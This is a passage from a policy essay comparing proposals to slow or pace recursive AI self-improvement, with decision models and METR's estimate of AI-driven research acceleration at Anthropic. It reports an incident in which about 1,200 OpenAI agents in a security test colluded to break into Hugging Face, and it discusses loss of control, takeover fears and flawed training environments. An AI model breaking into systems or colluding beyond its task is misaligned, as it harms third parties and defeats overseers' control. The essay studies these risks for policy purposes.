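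The rule therefore prevents little research when AI contributes little to its successor, and it slows a laboratory most when each new model is a much better researcher than the last. This is the best argument for the rule if a policymaker is unsure about takeoff speed, because a ban would prevent the same research whether or not fast self-improvement was possible.

### Is 14 days far too short?

Olle Häggström supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude are enough to put AI beyond Anthropic's control. He calculates that six 14-day waits would delay this by 84 days, assuming in Amodei's favour that nothing progresses during the waits. He adds that far fewer than six generations may be enough, which would make the delay even shorter.

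The 84 days of waiting matter more in a fast loop than a slow one. They add little to the three years that six generations take at six months each, but if each generation takes two weeks, the waits double the run from 12 weeks to 24. That is still less than the six-month response lag used as an example earlier, so Häggström's objection stands even in the case most favourable to the rule. With 60-day waits, the same six two-week generations would take about 15 months, and a government that needed six months to respond would have time.

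Fourteen days also gives outsiders very little time to learn anything. METR had unusual access and still needed months to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If the wait ends before the tests do, evaluators gain little more than an earlier start.

Häggström also complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do, and he would rather Anthropic stopped altogether. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom more than a year and may be as short as six months. On those figures, Anthropic could lose its place among the American companies after one or two 90-day waits, which explains why Amodei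 prefers a law that binds them all. But two to four such waits under that law could use up the country's lead over China, which limits how long the law could last without a similar rule there.

### What starts the clock

The waiting period applies only to models judged to have "significantly greater capabilities", and the arithmetic leaves out that judgment. A company could give its own researchers a series of slightly better models, each improvement below the threshold, and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait, so that small gains would add up.

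Companies could also respond by making fewer, larger jumps. If a company doubled the advance in each generation, it would wait half as often for the same total progress, but evaluators would have to assess a larger, less familiar change each time. A company that trained a model continuously might have no clear date on which the waiting period would start.

The exemption for safety work creates another gap. Anthropic may use a new model during the wait to test how models fail or to harden its systems. This is sensible, because a longer wait would otherwise delay the research it is meant to allow time for. But a method for finding flaws in a model's training can also produce a better model. Someone would have to check how the safety teams used their results, and the evaluators inside the company are the obvious people to do it.

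### OpenAI's ceiling on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes to limit the models themselves, based on their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss is the average of −ln(p) across a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gave the right fragment a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

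Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for tracking progress in prediction because most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from this simple process. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Under his proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

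This is a fixed limit with a condition for moving it, and in principle it works at any speed. Safety research may reach the milestone before any company reaches the limit if progress is gradual, while fast progress would bring companies to the limit early and keep them there. OpenAI's own data show how much the timing can change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would have been more than two years away at the old rate but is less than four months away at the new one.

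According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects fast progress and thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, a limit agreed now would soon restrict companies, provided they agreed on the number.

Choosing that number is difficult. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from tests of what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). A regulator who wanted to stop just short of a dangerous ability could not know what loss it corresponded to. Larsen and colleagues worry less about this because they think AI progress should slow down now for several reasons, regardless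 of exactly where the danger begins.

The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. Each company measures loss on its own data and divides text into fragments in its own way, so a loss of 0.9 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.9 at Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They also point out that Pachocki names nobody to adjudicate the limits. Without an adjudicator, each company would decide for itself whether the safety milestone had been reached.

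### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and explained why he would not rely on them. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan compares it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

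| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. On a smaller scale, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Over a longer period, the gap between loss and capability is wider. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A ceiling just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between those two models.

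In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a ceiling on loss would slow future progress, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models were improving overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and there is reason to expect a smaller slowdown, because the companies in the sample had no ceiling to work around, whereas companies under one would put more money and researchers into reinforcement learning.

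This is a serious weakness if the fear is a fast self-improvement loop. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then build smarter ones with the ceiling still in place. The proposal assumes that better pretraining will drive the acceleration. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 gives some support to this assumption, but the record of the previous three years is evidence against it.

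Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. They could easily avoid the limit by changing training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to something that does occur, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that switched to predicting several fragments at once, or added training data that happened to worsen the score. They would have to read the training code and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it was more capable than its score suggested.

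The third objection is that a ceiling on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn to pursue something other than what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is the most worrying of the three because a measure meant to give safety work more time could make the models less safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the limits are drawn, but so does OpenAI, and the figures for OpenAI's models support at least Kaplan's first point.

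Under a ceiling, as under a software pause, companies could accumulate algorithms that they are not yet allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues would therefore add a limit on research into pretraining algorithms, which brings the proposal close to the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty. They support the ceiling even without that limit because they think it would still slow development and that a first standard can be amended once it exists.

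Kaplan doesn't reject common limits. He would combine loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research, and outside auditors would check the results. These measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. Measuring the acceleration sets this regime apart from the other proposals, because policymakers would not have to guess the speed of the loop in advance. However, the rule would work only as well as that speed could be measured.

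### Where the proposals overlap

Most of these rules mix the two kinds of limit. Khanna's ban lasts until an agency lifts it, and Pachocki's ceiling is a fixed number whose removal depends on safety research. Amodei treats full recursive self-improvement as a bright line and wants an adjustable delay well before it to keep companies away. For someone who expects a fast loop, it is more useful to compare what happens when officials are late. The restricted activity stays forbidden under Khanna's ban and Pachocki's ceiling, but resumes after a set number of days under Amodei's waiting period. A small change to the law would reverse that, by letting the wait end only when the evaluators had finished their tests.

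| Proposal | What it limits | What lifts or changes it | Status in December 2026 | Speed it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and assistance | Human approval | Non-binding statement from 2024 | None, if approval is a real check; slow enough for people to review, in practice |
| Türk's call | Companies' use of recursive self-improvement | Research that makes it safe | Appeal to governments, September 2026 | Fast enough that limits should start now |
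| Heads of state's call | Frontier AI in general, through international oversight | Later negotiation | Joint statement, September 2026 | Slow enough to build institutions first |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively self-improve or alter their own controls | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval | Plan for a bill, announced in September 2026 | Fast, but not before Congress can act |
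| Amodei's waiting period for law | Use of a much more capable model to improve its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Expires by itself; an agency can lengthen it | Outline for legislation, November 2026 | Any speed at which evaluators can spot danger within one wait |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | The same use of its own frontier models, for 14 days | Expires by itself; the company can change it | Adopted as an experiment, November 2026 | Gradual, since 14 days is too short for most testing |
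| Pachocki's common limits | Models below an agreed pretraining loss | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Proposal to developers, November 2026 | Any speed, if pretraining drives the progress |
| Kaplan's combined measures | Models that reach limits on several measures, including research acceleration | New measurements | Proposal, December 2026 | None in advance, but slow enough to measure |

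## Does a belief about speed settle the choice?

Expecting AI self-improvement to be fast strengthens the case for a ban but doesn't settle the choice. Some of the people most convinced that AI research is accelerating oppose a halt, and some arguments for a halt apply even if progress is slow. The choice also depends on whether a ban would hold, whether warning signs would appear in time, how hard AI is to control, and what would be lost under a ban.

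### What 25 researchers thought in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger, whose interviews raised the specification problem, spoke to 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Nine were academics, seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously worked at one, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. They looked for leading researchers with varied views, including contrarians, and asked each one to recommend others, so the sample wasn't random. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and a language model helped sort the transcripts for the charts, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

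Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, people worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17, that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a lower count, based on one of the study's charts, of 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The two counts probably use different criteria. Both are majorities, but the difference of six people is a reason not to rely on either number.

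Some interviewees were worried even though they doubted that growth would become explosive. Sixteen of the interviews include such doubts on technical grounds. If 20 people rated the risk among the most severe, at least 11 of them must also have voiced these doubts. If the lower count is right, at least five must have.

Expectations differed by employer. Researchers at frontier laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics varied more, and several expected major obstacles. Former laboratory staff had mixed views, while the industry and nonprofit researchers mostly expected major obstacles. Those with little concern about the risk were largely academics. Laboratory researchers said they were confident because they had watched progress up close. Some added that strong believers are more likely to join a laboratory. More sceptical interviewees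 pointed out that companies with investors have reason to exaggerate.

The interviewees disagreed about red lines. One frontier-laboratory researcher thought verification would be a nightmare, and another thought any threshold chosen now could soon look silly and block useful work. A former laboratory researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost everyone favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, but these are compatible with a ban, and only five interviewees clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds.

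The study can't show whether people who expect faster progress are more likely to want a ban, because its charts group answers by employer, not expected speed. It also can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Even in a random sample of 25, a count of 20 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and with only seven laboratory researchers, one person's answer changes that group's result by 14 percentage points. The interviews also predate the acceleration that laboratories reported in 2026. They are more useful as a record of people's reasons, and the objections to red lines were mostly about definitions, enforcement and timing.

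### People who expect acceleration and oppose a halt

Dario Amodei is the clearest exception to the pattern. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. An incident at OpenAI had also alarmed him. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be taking a security test separately, had worked together to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Yet he proposed pacing, which he distinguished from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

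In November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a stop or a pause, none of them about speed: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Anthropic had made the first argument in May, warning that authoritarian governments with the best models would use them for automated repression. The third reason matters most, because Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He thinks the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make it very small.

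The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution will be enough. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

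Chan and colleagues also take a software-driven explosion seriously, but they don't propose a general ban. Their options include mandatory reporting, ways to pause particular research workloads, and limits on how much capability may rise in a given period. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They weigh the danger of an explosion against the downsides of delay and the risk that a government would abuse its powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. The risk of abuse is a poor argument for adjustable limits, since a regulator with discretion could favour one company more easily than a regulator enforcing the same ban on everybody.

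Others think a fast loop is a reason to race. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building them faster. Brose argues that a country behind in self-improving AI might never catch up, because the leader's AI would keep improving faster than its own. He concludes that the United States cannot slow down. His conclusion follows only if the winner can control what it builds and China would keep going while the United States waited.

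The evidence on China is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal didn't call for slowing down. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### Reasons to stop that don't depend on speed

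People who doubt a fast loop but still want self-improvement banned are harder to name. Of the two doubters quoted in Scientific American, Noah Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern, and Mark Riedl accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a hype train. Neither view is a reason for a ban. Narayanan comes closer, because he doubts that an explosion is near but thinks a fully closed loop might be a workable target for regulation.

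Several arguments for prohibition would apply at any takeoff speed, though. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. A slow project could lack both. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments halt.

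*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) offers an economic reason. In its model, ordinary households can't buy founders' stakes and other private shares in AI companies, so AI could displace them without giving them a share of the gains. Sufficiently risk-averse households would veto AI development, even at a permanent cost to themselves and even if the winners gained enough to compensate everyone. Being able to buy those shares would let them hedge the risk, so this is as much an argument for wider ownership as for a ban.

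People may also disagree about where the loop leads. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that met in October to list the conditions for going ahead with self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others' conditions ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI. Someone seems to have seriously wanted assurance that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

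Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks they differed so widely because they had different outcomes in mind. The outcome could be a much stronger version of today's AI, a system that controls its own robots and factories, or one that understands the world in ways no human could follow. Better computer security would help against a stronger version of today's AI, but it would do little against a system whose reasoning people couldn't follow. The group could have agreed exactly on takeoff speed and still have disagreed about this.

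### When a ban has the lower expected loss

A simple formula shows how these disagreements combine. Suppose a government must choose between a ban and an adjustable limit without knowing whether a fast loop is coming. Let

- p be the probability of a fast loop
- C be the cost of a ban that turns out to be needless
- L be the loss if a fast loop meets only an adjustable limit that nobody tightens in time
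- e be the chance that a ban holds
- s be the chance that warning comes early enough to tighten the adjustable limit.

If there is no fast loop, the adjustable limit costs nothing. If there is one, the limit fails with probability 1 − s, so its expected loss is

p(1 − s)L

A ban costs C if there is no fast loop. If there is one, the ban either holds and prevents the loss, or fails and leaves the government where it would have been with an adjustable limit. Its expected loss is

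(1 − p)C + p(1 − e)(1 − s)L

The ban therefore has the lower expected loss when

p > C / (C + e(1 − s)L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio of L to C. The table uses assumed values of C = 1 and L = 9, which make an unchecked fast loop nine times as bad as a needless ban.

| | No warning in time (s = 0) | 80% chance of warning in time (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
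| Ban certain to hold (e = 1) | 10% | 36% |
| Ban has a 30% chance of holding (e = 0.3) | 27% | 65% |

Someone can think a fast loop is more likely than another person does and still have less reason to want a ban. A person who gives a fast loop a 20% chance, but thinks that a ban would certainly hold and that no warning would come, should want the ban. A person who gives it a 60% chance, but expects the ban to fail and the warning to arrive, should prefer the adjustable limit.

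The numbers in the table are illustrative, but a few published guesses suggest where the real values might lie. One of Plan A's authors put the chance of an international slowdown lasting ten years intact at about 50%. With e at 0.5, the break-even probability ranges from 18% with no warning to 53% with an 80% chance of warning. For p, Davidson and Houlden's simulation suggests 60% if "fast" means more than three years of progress in one year, but only 20% if it means more than ten, so two people who accept the same simulation could reach different answers. Both figures apply once AI has taken over the research, and the chance for any particular year would be lower.

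A faster loop makes a government less likely to get its warning in time. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while e stays at 0.3, the break-even probability drops from 65% to 32%. So a belief about speed can justify a ban by lowering the break-even probability as well as by raising p.

The difficulty of alignment enters through L. Suppose losing control of AI would cost 90 times as much as a needless ban, and an unchecked fast loop has a 10% chance of causing it. Then L is 9, as in the table. The last case in the table, with e at 0.3 and s at 0.8, changes a great deal with that chance:

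| Chance that an unchecked fast loop ends in loss of control | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 95% |
| 10% | 9 | 65% |
| 50% | 45 | 27% |

Someone who counts human extinction as thousands of times worse than a needless ban will get a tiny break-even probability in almost every case, so the exact takeoff speed hardly matters to them. But their answer then depends on multiplying a very large number by probabilities nobody can measure, and a sceptic has good reason to distrust it.

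### Why certainty about speed may not be enough

The formula can't yet explain Amodei's or Brose's views. As p approaches 100%, a ban always scores better, because the formula counts the harm from a ban only if the loop isn't fast. A real ban would also do harm if the loop were fast. It could delay new medicines, and a country that obeyed it could lose its lead to a rival that didn't.

Suppose a ban costs C in both cases. It then has the lower expected loss when

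p > C / (e(1 − s)L)

With C = 1 and L = 9, a ban that is certain to hold now breaks even at an 11% probability of a fast loop if there is no chance of warning, and at 56% if there is an 80% chance. If the ban has a 30% chance of holding, the break-even probability is 37% with no chance of warning and 185% with an 80% chance. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, even somebody certain of a fast loop should reject the ban on those last assumptions.

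If the loss L were five times as large, the 185% would fall to 37%. This is roughly how Häggström and Amodei can both fear a fast loop but want different policies, since a different view of how likely AI is to escape control would be enough to divide them.

### Rivals and enforcement

Conitzer uses a two-player game to work out how rivals affect the choice. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage d to both. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2d.

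| Expected damage d | Best choice for each player | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Start | Both do better than if neither had started |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Start | Both do worse than if neither had started |
| Above 1 | Don't start, whatever the other does | Neither starts |

In the middle row, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each follows its own interest and both lose. An enforceable agreement would help both. If the damage is above 1, no agreement is necessary, because starting hurts the player who starts. Conitzer thinks most people at the October meeting would have put the damage much higher than 1.

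However, a second project may add no danger, because self-improvement might be disastrous whoever tries it or harmless whoever tries it. In that case, if d is above 1, each player does best by copying the other. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one does, the other loses nothing more by joining in. He finds it odd that players would end up both going ahead, and suggests that habit could be the reason. Companies have always pushed ahead, so everyone expects them to do the same with self-improvement.

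*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper on the same problem between countries, finds that a mutual moratorium can be in each country's own interest once the damage from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. Speed matters in these games only if it changes the damage or the benefit. A fast self-improvement loop may well change the benefit, as Brose argues, but it could also increase the damage.

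Whether countries could enforce an agreement is a separate matter. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, expects self-improvement to compress innovation from months to seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the time it takes to train a model. He doubts a halt is achievable, because verification systems take decades to build, training is easier to hide than a missile silo, and China is unlikely to take part. He still thinks a collective effort is worth attempting, which can be reasonable despite a low chance of success if the alternative looks bad enough.

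A slower takeoff might not make an agreement last much longer. When Gan doubles the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months, the latest month until which two countries can sustain their agreement moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. Growth in computing power shortens the follower's catch-up time by almost the same amount in both cases. But Gan keeps the leader's window for responding to a breach at 12 months, and a fast self-improvement loop would probably shorten it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that accumulating chips weaken a ban than that speed doesn't matter for enforcement.

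### Which disagreements are about speed

| Who disagrees | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| Narayanan and Cotra | Speed: whether people will remain a bottleneck in AI research |
| Amodei and Mowshowitz | Alignment: whether careful practice can make the risk very small |
| Amodei and Häggström | Alignment, and whether to stop while rivals continue |
| Brose and Scher and colleagues | Rivals, and whether the winner of a race would control its AI |
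| Goldstein and Scher and colleagues | Enforcement: how feasible it is to verify a halt and bring in China |
| Amodei and Ralston | Benefits: whether curing diseases requires more powerful general AI |

If everyone knew the takeoff speed, Narayanan and Cotra would disagree much less. The other disputes would continue, though the speed would affect some of them. For example, a very fast self-improvement loop would leave Amodei's evaluators less time to find a problem and make Brose's lost lead harder to recover.

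### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the choice as a single decision, but the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. According to Gan, a pause can reduce the risk even if researchers learn nothing during it, because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory then gets through the later, dangerous stages faster. In his example, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that starts after about 13 months of development raises the risk. Gan notes that catching up faster could also add risk if the danger each month rises more than proportionally with speed.

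The assumption about failed bans is also generous. A ban that collapses after several years could leave the world worse off than an adjustable limit would have, if chips and unused algorithms had accumulated while it lasted. But a ban that slows development for two years before it fails may have given safety researchers more time, a benefit the formula does not include.

It also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A government might give a delay to a company's profits and a delay to a cancer treatment the same value, but voters probably wouldn't. In *Hedging the Singularity*, people reject AI that would make society richer overall because they expect to be worse off themselves.

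Finally, a government has options besides a ban and an adjustable limit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND, which advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open because so much about the takeoff is unknown. This includes building the technology to verify agreements and preparing emergency plans. In the formula, this spending would raise both e and s. A higher e favours a ban and a higher s favours an adjustable limit, so preparing makes sense even if a government hasn't decided between them.

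A rule can also depend on how well researchers understand their work instead of how fast AI is progressing. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask researchers to explain selected pieces of work without help from AI. If nobody responsible for a piece of work understands it well enough, development that depends on it stops until somebody does. Researchers could pass or fail such an audit whether progress is fast or slow, so the proposal doesn't require a forecast of speed. It does require agreement on how much understanding is enough.

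## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounts for much of the speedup. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the estimate for the Associated Press on 5 November, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's estimate is the best measurement so far of how fast a leading laboratory is accelerating. Companies also publish more dramatic numbers, such as eight times as much code per engineer, but those mostly measure staff output.

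Output per worker, the rate of capability progress and the change in that rate are easy to confuse. AI can make each researcher several times as productive while the models improve only a little faster, because progress also depends on chips. The models can also improve faster than before without the pace rising any further. Suppose two laboratories' models each gain 15 points in a year on some test of capability, and then AI starts to help with the research:

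| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time speed-up | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fast loop | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

Both laboratories have an acceleration factor of 2 in year 2, but the rate keeps rising afterwards in only one of them. The change in the rate is therefore the most direct evidence about a fast loop, provided that AI is causing that change. The evidence from Anthropic extends roughly to the end of year 2.

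### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, records of training compute and staffing, and scores for released and unreleased models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Chan and Huamani note that it accepts model access and free usage from them.

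The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. METR compared how steeply AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. A steady rise on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete, so nearly doubling the slope is a large change.

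The confidence interval takes METR's way of analysing the scores as given. Other reasonable choices move the answer a good deal:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

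A figure of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain, but 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR warned that Anthropic's relatively slow progress in the earlier period could have pushed its estimate up, and a company catching up with its rivals accelerates even if the frontier doesn't. For a government that regulates the whole industry, 1.4 may be the more relevant number. But the 1.4 figure probably leaves out rivals' unreleased models, since METR's special access was to Anthropic, and unreleased models were part of the reason Anthropic's trend looked steep.

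METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would account for a 1.8x speedup if the total is 2x, but only 1.24x if the total is 1.3x. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It found that AI systems had yet to carry out major, high-impact training work independently, and it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Hiring is one candidate. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor.

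Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, writes that the redacted material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

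Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's since the summer. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In a separate review of the report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates are close, but they don't independently confirm one another because they all rely on data from one company.

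### A steeper trend or a single jump?

One unusually good model can make the trend in scores look steeper. Suppose a laboratory trains a much larger model than usual and its scores jump by ten points, but progress before and after the jump runs at the same pace. If someone fits a single line through the later scores, including the jump, the one-time gain will look like an acceleration.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using internally by the spring of 2026, could be such a model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its scores, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more compute than its trend predicted, progress could slow again once compute returned to that trend. The same analysis says Anthropic may also tune its models more heavily to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate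 the scores.

dprkay tried this explanation on METR's graph, with an AI model doing the redrawing. A jump at Mythos Preview fits the data quite well, but only if the trend afterwards is also steeper, at 1.63 times the old slope. Starting the steeper trend ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, gives 1.69. These are rough fits to a handful of points by someone with no access to the underlying data. Still, they suggest that a jump might explain some of METR's 1.9 but not all of it.

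Unreleased models are important evidence of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the recent internal models make that argument untenable, and that including them raises the estimate from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier to METR's 1.9. An analyst without access to a lab's internal models would have seen the acceleration later and with less confidence.

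### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in June, in *When AI builds itself*. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Claude's share of the code added to the codebase had passed 80% by May, up from single digits before February 2025, according to *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese technology site 智东西. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the numbers, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

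The share of code that AI writes shows who does the typing, and it can reach 100% without research getting much faster. The volume of code is more informative, but researchers also have to think, plan experiments, read results and talk to one another. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, works out how much an eightfold increase in code should be worth. Let M be the increase in code per person and β the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic model gives

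increase in research output per person = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done.

One might expect the answer to depend on whether extra code can stand in for other kinds of work. Kwa finds that it hardly does, because an eightfold rise in code already limits what could have happened:

| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Code written per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Research output per person |
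|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, leaving so little for it that they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup produces the same eightfold increase. In both cases, total research output rises to about 2.8 times its previous level.

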